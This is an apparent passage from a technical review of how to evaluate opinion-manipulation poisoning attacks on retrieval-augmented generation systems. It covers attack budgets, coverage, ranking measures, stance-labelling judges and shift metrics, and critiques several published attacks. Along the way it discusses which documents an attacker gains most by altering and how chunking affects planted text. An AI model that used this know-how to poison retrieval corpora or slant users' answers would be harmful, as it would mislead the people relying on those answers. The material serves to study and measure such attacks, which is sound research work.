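Gong and colleagues also score the efficiency of a budget. They divide the number of answers moved by the number of documents planted, call the result $\ell$ (written here to avoid confusion with the poisoning share), and convert it to a percentage:

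$$\mathrm{DLI}=\max\big(0,\;1-e^{1-\ell}\big)\times 100\%$$

The score, called the discourse leverage index, is zero if each document moves one answer or fewer. At the largest budget it fell only from 98.8% to 91.9%, but the formula implies that the number of answers moved per document, $\ell$, fell from about 5.5 to 3.5. An average political network has 197 questions, so ten documents moved about 55 answers and 20 moved about 70, which means that doubling the budget increased the total by less than a third. An evaluator should report $\ell$ itself, because the exponential in the formula compresses differences near the top of the scale.

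The effect of an attack budget also depends on the size of the context. With ten documents planted, Gong and colleagues varied the context from one place to nine. The share of questions with a planted document in the context rose from 17% to 42%, but ASV peaked at seven places (20.4%) and fell to 18.0% at nine. More places make it easier for a planted document to get in, but they also bring in more clean documents, which dilute it. Context size alone is therefore not enough to judge a system's exposure to an attack.

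### The choice of documents to alter

The effect of altering five documents can depend on which five the attacker picks. In its main experiments, *Topic-FlipRAG* alters the five target-side documents least relevant to the topic's questions, which makes the attacker's task harder. Gong and colleagues then repeated the attack with the five most relevant ones.

| Documents altered | Target stance in top three, before | After | ASV | ASV minus clean value |
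|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five least relevant | 42.6% | 70.2% | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Five most relevant | 42.6% | 79.2% | 0.72 | 0.44 |

ASV again measures the size of the change, regardless of direction. With the clean value subtracted, choosing the most relevant documents made the attack about a fifth stronger with the same attack budget. A real attacker would presumably choose them, so the main results probably understate the effect five altered documents can have. The test used one generator and probably only the society topics, so the gain may be different for other subjects.

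In a context of three documents, the rise from 42.6% to 70.2% means that the attack increased the average number of target-stance documents from 1.3 to 2.1, a difference of less than one document per question.

### Spreading documents over many questions

In *DiscourseFlip*, Gong and colleagues compare attacks by the number of documents planted per 100 questions. They give 500 each for *PoisonedRAG* and *FlippedRAG*, 23.8 for *Topic-FlipRAG* and 6.8 for their own attack. These rates are per 100 questions targeted, whether or not the answers change, although the paper describes them as the number of documents needed to affect 100 questions. Their own attack plants ten documents for each of 40 root topics, or 400 documents for 5,843 questions, which gives 6.8 per 100.

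The number of attack documents per 100 questions therefore depends on the size of the question set. Yang and colleagues' heaviest attack uses seven documents per topic, which works out to 140 per 100 questions because they asked only five questions on each topic. If they had asked 40, the same seven documents would have worked out to 17.5 per 100.

A fairer cost divides by the answers that moved. Gong and colleagues call the share of such answers coverage, and their attack tries to maximise it. Let $Q$ be the questions around a root topic and $P$ the set of planted documents. A document $p$ covers the questions

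$$S(p)=\{\,q\in Q:\ p\text{ is in the context for }q,\text{ and the answer moves to the target stance}\,\}$$

and the coverage of the whole set is

$$\mathrm{Coverage}(P)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\,\Big|\bigcup_{p\in P}S(p)\Big|$$

The union sign means that an answer counts once even if several planted documents are in its context. Five planted documents cover ten questions if they are all retrieved for the same ten, and 50 if their sets of ten don't overlap. An attacker with a fixed budget therefore gains by planting each document for a part of the network that the others don't reach.

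With the BGE retriever and Llama 3.1 as the generator, *DiscourseFlip* reached 32.5% coverage when the target stance was con and 27.1% when it was pro. That is 21 and 25 planted documents per 100 answers moved, respectively, or three to four times the headline figure of 6.8.

Gong and colleagues also ran the *Topic-FlipRAG* attack on the same questions, with the same ten documents per root topic. Their main table gives its coverage as 12.8% for con and 9.0% for pro. Both figures are probably errors, because the results by category average 20.3% and 13.2%, and the efficiency scores in both tables fit these higher numbers. With the corrected figures, *Topic-FlipRAG* needs 34 documents per 100 answers moved for con and 52 for pro. *DiscourseFlip* is still more efficient, but by a factor of about two rather than the 3.5 implied by the published costs of 23.8 and 6.8.

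### Measuring the attack on the retriever

Before looking at the answers, most of these studies measure how far the attack changed the ranking. Three measures recur:

- **Change in the top three.** The evaluator takes the share of target-stance documents in the top three after the attack and subtracts the share before it. The result runs from -1 to 1.
- **Ranking attack success rate (RASR).** In *FlippedRAG* and *Topic-FlipRAG*, this is the share of planted documents that rise in rank, averaged over the questions. A rise of one place counts as a success.
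- **Average rank gain.** This is the number of places that planted documents climb, with falls counted as negative. *FlippedRAG* describes it as an average of the total gain for each question, so its figures may add up the gains of several documents.

Only the change in the top three depends on which passages reach the generator, and it assumes that three do. A test in *Topic-FlipRAG* shows how misleading the other two measures can be. Gong and colleagues grouped queries from MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries and web passages, into 29 topics of about 22 questions each. For each topic, they took the 1,000 most relevant passages and tried to promote the one with the lowest average rank. The attacks in this test had full access to the ranking model.

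| Attack | Raised in rank | Average gain in places | In top 50 | In top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 93.2% | 245 | 0.5% | 40.6% |
| PAT | 89.6% | 208 | 0.3% | 33.9% |
| PoisonedRAG | 64.4% | 74 | 2.9% | 11.2% |
| Topic-FlipRAG | 99.3% | 521 | 18.4% | 79.5% |

Collision and PAT are earlier methods that compute a trigger from the ranking model. Collision raised its passage's rank in 93% of cases, but put it in the top 50 in under 1%. A passage that starts near the bottom of 1,000 and climbs 245 places is still around 750th, so it will not reach a generator that receives only the top three or five documents.

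PoisonedRAG has a much lower success rate than Collision and less than a third of its average gain, yet its passages reached the top 50 six times as often. This is probably because this version puts one of the topic's questions at the front of the passage, which then ranks very highly for that question and barely moves for the rest. One question in 22 is 4.5%, close to the 2.9% of cases in which the passage reached the top 50. Averaging over all the questions hides the difference between a large gain on one question and a modest gain on many.

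The measures agree more closely on ProCon, because the planted documents are already on the topic and need to rise only a little in the ranking. *Topic-FlipRAG* tested the attack there without access to the retrievers' internals, except for a BERT ranking model included for comparison. Each cell of the next table gives the figure for con as the target, then the figure for pro.

| Ranking model | Documents raised in rank | Rise in target-stance share of top three |
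|---|---|---|
| BERT (full access) | 79% / 75% | 45 / 37 points |
| Contriever | 52% / 49% | 26 / 22 points |
| ANCE | 46% / 42% | 20 / 21 points |
| DPR | 42% / 42% | 19 / 16 points |

The rise in the top three was roughly half as large without access to the model. A result from an attack with full access is therefore a poor estimate of what an outsider could achieve.

*FlippedRAG* lets us check the ranking measures against the answers. Chen and colleagues report both for 16 combinations of retriever, target stance and attack version, with Llama-3 as the generator. Across these combinations, the share of answers moved correlates at 0.86 with the change in the top three, 0.85 with the average rank gain and 0.77 with the success rate. The differences are small and each combination covers only 30 topics, but the order is what one would expect.

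An attack can also move answers without changing any ranks. As a comparison, Chen and colleagues added a fixed sentence to some documents on the opposing side, saying that experts dispute the documents' claims. This moved the answer towards pro on 40% of topics and towards con on 27%, but ranking measures don't apply to it. Ranking measures can help explain why an attack works, but a low value doesn't prove that a system is safe.

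### From the ranking to the answer

*DiscourseFlip* uses the name RASR for a different quantity, the share of questions with at least one planted document in the context. This measure is more useful because it counts only documents that the generator reads, but its figures aren't comparable with those of the two earlier papers. The table shows this version of RASR and coverage for two of the attacks that Gong and colleagues tested, with Llama 3.1 as the generator. In each cell, the first figure is for a pro target and the second is for a con target.

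| Attack and retriever | Planted document in context | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| DiscourseFlip, BGE | 44.5% / 38.6% | 27.1% / 32.5% |
| DiscourseFlip, DPR | 23.3% / 21.0% | 14.0% / 17.3% |
| DiscourseFlip, Qwen-Embedding | 16.3% / 13.4% | 12.1% / 13.7% |
| PoisonedRAG, BGE | 8.8% / 14.0% | 8.5% / 14.6% |
| PoisonedRAG, DPR | 4.2% / 7.7% | 6.0% / 9.1% |
| PoisonedRAG, Qwen-Embedding | 0.8% / 1.4% | 4.5% / 4.8% |

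The same ten documents entered the context almost three times as often with the BGE retriever as with Qwen-Embedding, so a budget means little unless the evaluator also names the retriever.

In some rows, more answers moved towards the target than had a planted document in their context. With Qwen-Embedding, for example, PoisonedRAG got a planted document into the context for 0.8% of questions, yet 4.5% of answers moved towards the target. The formula for coverage would rule this out, because it counts an answer only if a planted document is in its context, but in the experiments Gong and colleagues counted every answer whose label moved towards the target. At least 3.7% of the answers must therefore have moved without a planted document, through chance variation in the generator or the judge.

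Every coverage figure includes some noise of this kind. Subtracting 4 percentage points as a rough correction leaves *DiscourseFlip* at about 29% for con and 23% for pro with BGE, and *Topic-FlipRAG* at about 16% and 9%. The correction makes little difference for a strong attack, but it removes nearly all of the apparent effect of a weak one. Noise affects ASV less, because ASV is signed in this paper and random changes in the two directions cancel. For PoisonedRAG with Qwen-Embedding, ASV was at most 0.5%.

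Chunking can also keep planted text from reaching the model. Hu and colleagues point out that fragments of a planted passage match the question less well than the whole. The attacker usually doesn't know the chunk size, which operators often choose by testing several on a small set of questions. *DiscourseFlip*'s 500-token documents fit within its 512-token passages, but a system with 256-token chunks would split each document at least once. In tests under realistic conditions, Hu and colleagues' passages were up to six times as effective at biasing opinions as attacks designed for that purpose. Chunking can therefore greatly change how two attacks with equal budgets compare.

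### What a budget report should state

A report needs enough detail for readers to convert the attack budget into any of these units. The table shows the conversions for the heaviest pro attack in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Documents planted | 7 per topic, 294 in all, all of them new |
| Questions that share them | 5 per topic |
| Documents on the topics before planting | 1,478 ProCon passages on 42 topics, average 35 |
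| Poisoning share | 18.9% averaged over topics, 16.6% pooled |
| Share of the corpus | 0.6% for all topics, 0.013% for one |
| Planted text | 45 to 82 words per document, no triggers |
| Retriever and context | BGE-large, 5 documents |
| Planted documents in the context | 1.743 on average, or 35% |

If the attacker alters existing documents, the report should also say how the evaluator chose them and whether the edit limit includes any trigger. If the system splits documents, the report should give the chunk size and count both planted documents and chunks. If the attacker can query the system, the budget should also include the number of queries. *FlippedRAG* sets no limit on queries, so its budget of three to ten documents understates what the attack requires.

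A study needs at least three attack budgets and a clean run, all with the same version of the generator, to show whether the effect is still growing as the budget increases. It also needs to report both the average number of planted documents in the context and the share of questions with none. An average of 1.743 could mean that most questions had one or two planted documents, or that about a third had five and the rest had none. In the second case, most of the answers would have come from a clean context.

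## Labelling the stance of each answer

Once the system has answered every question, a judge model usually labels the stance of each answer, and its mistakes carry over into the final score. An evaluator should define the labels, choose the judge and decide what information it receives before running it, then check a sample of its labels against labels assigned by people.

### Writing the definitions

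Few answers to a contested question are a plain yes or no, so the definitions of the stance labels have to cover the cases in between. The table applies workable rules to invented answers to "Should genetic testing be regulated?"

| Invented answer | Label | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, although ancestry tests need only light rules." | Pro | Support with limits is still support |
| "Both sides have a case, but the harm from false results makes oversight necessary." | Pro | The conclusion counts for more than the even-handed opening |
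| "Supporters point to privacy and opponents to cost, and experts disagree." | Neutral | Both sides appear and neither wins |
| "Some countries license the laboratories that run these tests." | Neutral | A description of current practice takes no side |
| "Critics warn that regulation would raise prices and delay useful tests." | Con | Only one side's arguments appear, with no reply |

The last rule is the most debatable. A judge that looks only for the answer's own opinion would label an answer neutral if it only reports what critics think. But one-sided documents are likely to produce this kind of answer, so how the judge labels it could change the result of a whole study. *FlippedRAG*, *Topic-FlipRAG* and *Factual Yet One-Sided* don't print the judge's instructions, so readers can't tell how the judges treated such answers.

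The judge should receive the answer, the question and the topic's position statement. It shouldn't receive the retrieved documents, the target stance or the name of the run, because signs that an answer came from an attacked system may lead the judge to label an ambiguous sentence as slanted. The evaluator should shuffle the answers from all runs together and label them with one fixed version of the judge. Otherwise an update to the judge between runs could look like an effect of the attack.

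### The judges in use

| Study | Judge | What it labels | Same family as a generator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FlippedRAG* | Qwen2.5-72B | Stance, three labels | No |
| *Topic-FlipRAG* | Qwen2.5-72B | Stance, three labels | Yes, Qwen2.5-7B |
| *DiscourseFlip* | qwen-plus | Stance | Yes, Qwen3-8B |
| *Factual Yet One-Sided* | gpt-5-mini | Stance, three labels, with refusals separate | No |
| *Confundo* | A small classifier trained on Twitter posts | Sentiment | No |

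*FlippedRAG* and *Topic-FlipRAG* justify their judge only by its large number of parameters, and neither reports a check against human labels. A large model probably interprets text better than a small one, but we can't tell from its size how often it mistakes a hedged pro answer for a neutral one.

A judge from the generator's own model family may also label a slanted answer as balanced when another model would catch the slant, because the judge and generator share much of their training. This matters most when a study compares generators. In *Topic-FlipRAG*, Gong and colleagues conclude that Llama 3.1 is more vulnerable than Qwen2.5. With the Contriever retriever, however, their attack's average shift beyond the clean value was 0.26 (con) and 0.24 (pro) for Llama, against 0.25 in both directions for Qwen. A slight difference in how a Qwen judge labels the two models' answers could create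 or hide gaps of that size.

*DiscourseFlip* also uses a judge model when building its attack, to test whether each draft document produces the target stance. If the same model then scores the results, the attack may succeed partly by exploiting that model's mistakes. Evaluators should use a separate judge for scoring.

Yang and colleagues avoided the family problem by using an OpenAI judge for generators from five other companies.

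### Why sentiment is not stance

Sentiment is the tone of a text, positive or negative, while stance is the side it supports. The two can differ, as in this invented answer to the question about genetic testing: "Unregulated tests have terrified healthy people, missed dangerous mutations and leaked private records. Leaving this market alone would be a disaster." The answer supports regulation, but a sentiment classifier would probably label it negative because of its tone, and an evaluator who treats negative as con would record the wrong stance. An answer against regulation can also have a positive tone: "Families love these tests, and the market is thriving without new rules."

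In *Topic-FlipRAG*, Gong and colleagues call the distinction between sentiment and stance critical. They measured the sentiment of their planted documents with the Twitter-trained classifier and the stance with their judge model. In *Confundo*, Hu and colleagues used the same sentiment classifier to score the system's answers to ProCon questions. Of the answers from Qwen3-8B, 6% were negative without an attack, 60% with *Confundo*'s planted passages, and at most 10% with the attacks from *Topic-FlipRAG* and *FlippedRAG*.

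The rise of 54 percentage points shows that the planted text reached the generator and changed the tone of about half the answers, but it doesn't show how many answers moved to con. A negative answer is also a con answer in Hu and colleagues' printed example, on whether AI benefits humanity, but a negative answer on genetic testing could be pro. The 6% isn't the share of con answers in the clean run either, because a calmly worded argument against a policy may count as neutral in tone.

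The comparison with the two rival attacks is also uneven. Hu and colleagues trained their passage writer to produce the target sentiment, though with a different sentiment tool, whereas the rival attacks aim at stance. A rival attack could have shifted an answer to con in neutral language, which this measure would miss. Hu and colleagues suggest that the rival texts often weren't retrieved or had little influence on the generator. That is plausible, since their test system splits documents into small chunks, but the sentiment figures can't distinguish this from a change in stance without a change in sentiment.

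The paper's claim of a sixfold advantage in biasing opinions matches the ratio of 60% to 10%. Subtracting the clean baseline of 6% from both gives 54 points against at most 4, a ratio of more than 13. Both ratios compare changes in tone. Anyone with the saved answers could easily check whether stance changed too by running a stance judge over them.

Stance models can also mistake criticism of an alternative for opposition to the position itself. The document classifier in Yang and colleagues' defence labelled two texts con because they condemned online voting, although both did so to support voting machines. A validation sample should therefore include answers that support a position by attacking the alternative.

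### Checking the judge against people

Yang and colleagues report the most detailed check of a judge in these studies. They sampled 50 of 825 clean answers, drawing separately from each label the judge had assigned. A model drafted reference labels and an author reviewed them, with the judge's own labels stored separately. The judge, gpt-5-mini, agreed with the reference labels on 45 of the 50 answers (90%), with a kappa of 0.850.

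Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. If $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected from two unrelated sets of labels with the same frequencies, then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The reported figures imply that $p_e$ was one third, as expected if the sample held about equal numbers of pro, con and neutral labels. If 80% of the labels were neutral instead and the rest were evenly split, $p_e$ would be 0.66, and the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.71.

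The agreement is encouraging but imprecise, because with 50 answers its 95% interval runs from about 79% to 96%. A reviewer who starts from a model's draft may also accept doubtful labels they wouldn't have chosen themselves, which would raise the agreement. The paper doesn't report which labels the five disagreements involved, which matters because swapping pro and con changes the score twice as much as swapping pro and neutral.

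All 50 answers were also clean, so the check can't show how accurately the judge labels attacked or defended answers. Attacked answers may be easier to label because more of them are openly one-sided. Defended answers are probably harder because Yang and colleagues' full defence tells the generator to weigh both sides. An answer may present both sides and still favour one, and a judge could label it neutral for its form alone.

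Errors that stay the same across runs do limited damage. Suppose the judge labels a share $e$ of pro answers neutral, and does the same to con answers. If its errors on neutral answers cancel out, then

$$s_{\text{measured}}=(1-e)\,s_{\text{true}}$$

With $e$ at 10%, a true shift of 0.37 appears as 0.33. The attack looks slightly weaker than it is, but the shift is not an artefact of the judge's labelling.

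Labelling errors that differ between runs can make a defence look more effective than it is. For example, an attacked run and a defended run might each produce 100 answers, of which 40 are actually pro and 60 neutral. If the judge labels 5 of the pro answers neutral in the attacked run and 15 in the defended run, the score falls from 0.35 to 0.25. The defence seems to have removed 0.10 of skew, but it has only made the answers harder for the judge to label. This apparent reduction is larger than the 0.07 shift that two pro documents per topic caused in Yang and colleagues' experiment.

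Running the same test twice won't reveal such errors, because a judge that always mistakes negative wording for opposition would make the same mistake both times. Chen and colleagues put their questions twice to a system with nothing planted in it and found that 7% to 10% of answers counted as manipulated. This measures the randomness of the generator and the judge together.

### How well judges do elsewhere

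Other recent studies of stance and political slant suggest that people often disagree about these labels. In *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of group deliberation, four graduate students labelled 40 statements as oppose, neutral or support. All four agreed on only 15, and their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.397. The researchers then compared the model with each student in turn, using the consensus of the other three as the standard. The model was at least as close to that consensus as the student was in 150 of 160 comparisons.

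A model can therefore match a careful person and still be unreliable on a single statement. The kappa is also low compared with Yang and colleagues' 0.850. Short answers to direct questions are probably easier to label than remarks from a discussion, but the model-drafted reference labels may account for part of the difference.

*Stakeholder Suite* (2025), which describes a tool for mapping public debates, cites an earlier estimate that humans classify stance across topics with an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 means no missed or false labels. The tool's own labels came close to that score on 350 arguments about an energy project.

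Agreement among several judge models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because models can share a bias. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), three people and three judge models rated the same 200 answers. The models agreed with one another about as much as the people did (average pairwise correlations of 0.79 and 0.77). In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) asked people and models to rank prompts on political topics by how likely a real user was to have typed them. There, the models agreed with one another far more than the people did (0.65 against 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1), but they ranked machine-written prompts above real ones, while the people ranked the two about equally.

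Judges are best tested on the answers they are most likely to mislabel. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) tests its three judges on 100 answers from the condition in which they agreed least. Three people rated each answer from far left to far right on a seven-point scale. Their average rating correlated with the judges' average at 0.626, so the judges' scores explain about 39% of the variation in the human ratings. That is enough to detect a general trend, but not to trust the label on each answer. *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026) similarly checks a simpler label, whether an argument is political at all, by sampling separately from arguments on which the models were confident and those on which they were uncertain.

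People who see a proposed label tend to accept it if it is defensible, so checks that show annotators the judge's labels can overstate agreement. Two annotators assessed 35 labels this way for *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), a study of model responses to politicians' posts. The check was still useful because it showed that some of the judge's errors came from posts that weren't controversial.

For a stance attack, the evaluator should sample clean, attacked and defended answers separately. At least two people should label them without seeing the judge's labels or the name of the run. With 200 answers from each run and judge accuracy near 90%, the margin of error on that accuracy is about four percentage points for each run and six for the difference between two runs. A table of human labels against judge labels for each run would show whether the judge's mistakes favour one side.

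### Refusals, blocked answers and unreadable labels

Some answers get no stance label. The generator may decline to take a position, a content filter may block the answer, or the judge may return output the evaluation software can't parse. Yang and colleagues leave these cases out of the score and report how many there were.

Counting refusals as neutral would move the score towards zero. If half of the answers turned into refusals at random, the score would fall by about half, even though the remaining answers kept their stance. A defence that only caused refusals would seem to restore balance. *FlippedRAG* and *Topic-FlipRAG* describe only three labels, so their judge probably labelled refusals neutral. Chen and colleagues count a move from pro to neutral as a success for an attacker who wants con answers, so an attack that made the model refuse could be counted as changing its opinion.

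Leaving these answers out means the runs may no longer cover the same questions. In Yang and colleagues' heaviest attack with pro documents, Gemma-4-31B lost 18 of its 210 answers, 11 to filters and seven to refusals. With con documents, it lost one to filters and eight to refusals. The questions were the same in both runs, so something in the pro documents or the resulting answers probably set off the filters. The other three models in that comparison lost at most five answers per run. None of the losses came from unreadable judge output, since the blocked, refused and included answers add up to 210 in every run.

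An evaluator can work out how much the missing answers could matter. If $n$ of $N$ answers have a label and their score is $s$, the score for all $N$ must lie between

$$\frac{ns-(N-n)}{N}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{ns+(N-n)}{N}$$

The lower limit counts every missing answer as con, and the upper limit counts every one as pro. For Gemma with pro documents, the reported score is +0.318, with a lower limit of +0.205 and an upper limit of +0.376. Counting the missing answers as neutral gives +0.290. Gemma's answers therefore leaned pro overall, whatever the stance of the missing ones, but the size of the lean is less certain than the reported score suggests.

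Yang and colleagues made a similar check in their main experiment with Claude Opus 4.8. They counted refusals as con, neutral or pro in turn, and the estimated benefit of their defence stayed in the same direction in every setting. This check was easy to pass because each run had lost only one to four of its 210 answers, which can change a score by at most 0.02. The same check on Gemma's results would have been a harder test.

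To compare defended and undefended runs, Yang and colleagues use only the questions with a valid answer in both. This keeps the questions identical, but the result applies only to questions that the system answers both times. An evaluator should report this result alongside the worst-case limits and the number of refusals in each run. A rise in refusals under attack is itself a finding, because users get less help on those questions.

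The number of refusals also depends on the generator's instructions. Yang and colleagues told their generators not to refuse, so a deployed system without that instruction may refuse more often.

### What three labels hide

Three labels record only which side an answer takes. "Regulation may be worth considering" and "Regulation is urgently needed" are both pro, so an attack that turns one into the other leaves the score unchanged. An attack can also remove the doubts from an answer that already favours the attacker's side without changing the score. However, a small change in hedging near a boundary can move an answer from neutral to pro, and this counts as much as a far larger change in the argument.

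A graded scale can separate a slight lean from a strong one, as the seven-point ratings in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* do. But finer scales give raters more room to disagree. An evaluator can collect graded ratings and convert them to three labels for comparison with earlier work, provided they fix the cut-off points before anyone sees the results.

Even a graded scale doesn't record which arguments an answer includes. An answer rated neutral might list four objections to regulation and one reason for it, then conclude that experts disagree. Yang and colleagues compared clean answers with and without their defence and found that the average stance hardly differed (+0.033 with it and +0.043 without). But when GPT-5.4 rated how well each answer covered the relevant arguments on a five-point scale, the average was 4.5 with the defence and 4.0 without.

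Ratings of this kind need their own validation. On 49 pairs of answers that two people also rated, GPT-5.4 put the improvement in coverage at 0.74 points, roughly twice the human raters' figures of 0.35 and 0.43. A simpler method is to list the main arguments on each side of a topic in advance and have the judge mark which ones each answer mentions. People can check those marks more easily than an overall rating, and the counts would reveal an attack that removes one side's arguments even if every answer is still labelled neutral.

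## Turning stance labels into a measure of shift

After labelling every answer, the evaluator measures how much the labels differ between the clean run and the attacked run. The studies use several measures for this, some of which are the same quantity under different names. They also use the name average stance variation (ASV) for two quantities that can differ widely on the same answers.

### The measures on ten invented answers

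Suppose a system answers ten questions and the attacker wants pro answers. The evaluator asks the clean system the questions twice and the attacked system once.

| Question | Clean run | Clean run repeated | Attacked run | Change under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Con | Con | Neutral | +1 |
| 2 | Con | Con | Pro | +2 |
| 3 | Neutral | Neutral | Pro | +1 |
| 4 | Neutral | Neutral | Pro | +1 |
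| 5 | Neutral | Pro | Neutral | 0 |
| 6 | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | 0 |
| 7 | Neutral | Neutral | Con | -1 |
| 8 | Neutral | Con | Neutral | 0 |
| 9 | Pro | Pro | Pro | 0 |
| 10 | Pro | Neutral | Pro | 0 |

A con label scores 0, a neutral label 1 and a pro label 2. Let $x_i$ be the score of question $i$ in the clean run and $y_i$ its score in the attacked run, with $n$ questions in all. Let $d$ be +1 if the target stance is pro and -1 if it is con.

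OMSR in *FlippedRAG* is the share of answers that move closer to the target:

$$\mathrm{OMSR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[d\,(y_i-x_i)>0\big]$$

A move from con to neutral counts as much as a move from con to pro. *DiscourseFlip* calculates coverage by applying the same formula across a network of questions.

Chen and colleagues define ASV as the average movement towards the target, so movement away from it counts as negative:

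$$\mathrm{ASV}_{\text{signed}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}d\,(y_i-x_i)$$

ASV in *Topic-FlipRAG* ignores direction, and its corrected version subtracts the clean value:

$$\mathrm{ASV}_{\text{abs}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|y_i-x_i|,\qquad \Delta\mathrm{ASV}=\mathrm{ASV}_{\text{abs}}-\mathrm{ASV}_{\text{clean}}$$

The attacker in *DiscourseFlip* tries to minimise the mean distance from the target score $T$, which is 2 for pro and 0 for con:

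$$D=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|y_i-T|$$

In the same notation, Yang and colleagues' stance score is

$$s=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-1)$$

The ten answers give these values:

| Measure | Clean run against its repeat | Clean run against attacked run |
|---|---|---|
| OMSR | 10% | 40% |
| Signed ASV | -0.1 | 0.4 |
| Absolute ASV | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Absolute ASV minus clean value | – | 0.3 |
| Mean distance from target | 1.0, then 1.1 | 1.0, then 0.6 |
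| Stance score | 0, then -0.1 | 0, then +0.4 |

### Three names for one quantity, and one name for two

Signed ASV, the fall in mean distance and the rise in the stance score are all 0.4 here, and this is no accident. The target lies at the end of the scale, so each step towards it shortens the distance by one and moves the stance score by one. As long as both runs have labels for the same questions,

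$$\mathrm{ASV}_{\text{signed}}=D_{\text{before}}-D_{\text{after}}=d\,(s_{\text{after}}-s_{\text{before}})$$

A reader can therefore compare a change in stance score from one study with a signed ASV from another without converting either. The starting distance is also the largest signed ASV the attack could reach. In the example it is 1.0, so the attack achieved 40% of the possible shift.

If $F$ is the average number of steps towards the target per answer and $B$ is the average number away from it, signed ASV is $F-B$ and absolute ASV is $F+B$, so absolute ASV is always $2B$ higher. In the example, $F$ is 0.5 and $B$ is 0.1, which gives a signed ASV of 0.4 and an absolute ASV of 0.6.

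*DiscourseFlip* uses the signed version but reports it as a percentage without defining what it is a percentage of. An ASV of 25.6% probably means 0.256 steps. If it meant 25.6% of the two-step maximum, some results would be hard to believe. For example, ASV is 36.2% and coverage is 36.3% for entertainment questions with a con target, so nearly every answer that moved would have had to jump from pro to con.

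OMSR leaves out $B$, which can make a useless attack look moderately successful. Chen and colleagues tested an attack that hides instructions to the model in documents. With a pro target, it moved eight of 30 answers towards pro, for an OMSR of 27%. But its signed ASV was 0.03, a net gain of one step over all 30 answers, so the other answers must have moved at least seven steps towards con in total.

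Something similar may have happened in *DiscourseFlip*. With the BGE retriever, Qwen3 as generator and a pro target, coverage was 26.9% but ASV was only 7.5%. If these percentages count steps per 100 questions, the answers moved at least 27 steps towards pro and at least 19 towards con. Chance is unlikely to explain the 19, because the figures in the same table for an attack that had almost no effect on Qwen3 imply only about five steps away from the target per 100 questions. Perhaps some documents that favoured the root topic led to con answers on neighbouring questions, or perhaps the judge scored those answers against the wrong position. Either way, the 27% coverage describes the result poorly without the ASV.

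### Why two clean runs differ by 0.24

When Chen and colleagues repeated a clean run, signed ASV was -0.03 for Llama-3, 0.07 for Mixtral and 0.06 for Vicuna. In *Topic-FlipRAG*, the clean value averages about 0.24, half the attacked value of 0.49. Its generator ran at a temperature of 1.0, which makes word choice fairly random, so its answers may have been less stable. But *Topic-FlipRAG* uses the absolute value, which would produce a gap like this even if the two systems were equally stable.

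Suppose that on every question the system gives a neutral answer 87% of the time, a pro answer 6.5% of the time and a con answer 6.5% of the time, all by chance. Write $p$ for 6.5%. Two runs can differ in two ways. One answer is neutral and the other takes a side, with probability $4p(1-2p)$, which is a difference of one step. Or the answers take opposite sides, with probability $2p^2$, a difference of two steps. The average difference is

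$$4p(1-2p)+2\cdot 2p^2=4p(1-p)=4\times 0.065\times 0.935\approx 0.24$$

Absolute ASV is 0.24 even though nothing has shifted. It would still be about 0.24 with ten thousand questions, because absolute differences are never negative and so can't cancel out.

In this model, signed changes cancel on average. Over $n$ questions, their mean varies around zero with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{4p/n}$, or 0.09 for 30 questions, so values between -0.03 and 0.07 are to be expected. Cancellation hides much of the movement in Chen and colleagues' figures. For Llama-3, two of the 30 answers moved towards the target, but the net change was one step in the opposite direction. At least three steps must therefore have been away from the target, which makes the absolute ASV at least 0.17.

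OMSR also has a floor above zero, because it counts chance movement in one direction. The model above gives a floor of 12%, and the repeated runs in *FlippedRAG* gave 7% to 10%.

The 87% is only one way to reach 0.24, which would also result if the answers to about half the questions sat on the border between two labels, with an even chance of either, and the labels for the rest never changed. That is probably nearer the truth, because some questions are much more settled than others. It also suggests using a continuous scale, on which a small change of wording in a borderline answer would move the score only slightly instead of by a whole step.

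*Epistemic Bias Injection* (2025) offers a scale of this kind. It takes passages that argue different stances on one topic, turns them into vectors, and finds the direction in which the vectors vary most. A passage's position along that direction is its polarity score. The scores had an average rank correlation of 0.91 with human ratings, which ranged from strong opposition to strong support. Rank correlation tests only the order of the scores, so a shift of 0.2 need not represent the same change in stance at both ends of the scale. The score is also meant for passages, so an evaluator would have to validate it on answers. Because each topic has its own direction, the evaluator would also have to put topics on a common scale before averaging.

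### What subtracting the clean value does

The clean correction in *Topic-FlipRAG* is sensible, and without it the attack would look about twice as strong as it was. But the correction assumes that the attacked run has all the random variation of a clean run in addition to the attack's effect, when a successful attack removes some of that variation.

If an attack on the same system, with 87% neutral answers, makes every answer pro, the neutral answers move one step, the con answers two and the pro answers none. The average shift is therefore $0.87+2\times 0.065=1.0$. All movement is towards the target, so absolute ASV is also 1.0. Subtracting 0.24 gives 0.76, which understates the true shift.

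The same proportion holds for weaker attacks of this kind. If the attack turns a share $a$ of the answers pro and leaves the rest to chance, the true shift is $a$ and the corrected figure is

$$a\times 1.0+(1-a)\times 0.24-0.24=0.76\,a$$

On this model, a corrected value of 0.25 would mean a true shift of about 0.33.

Absolute ASV can also overstate the net shift. Suppose planted documents make the system more opinionated without favouring either side, so that its answers become 60% neutral, 20% pro and 20% con. The net shift is zero, but absolute ASV against the clean run is 0.48, almost exactly the reported value. The averages in *Topic-FlipRAG* can't rule this out, but other evidence in the paper makes it unlikely. The share of target-stance documents in the context rose, and in a case study on binge-watching most answers became pro under one attack and con under the other. The attack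 almost certainly pushed answers in the intended direction, but measuring how far would require computing a signed average from the saved labels.

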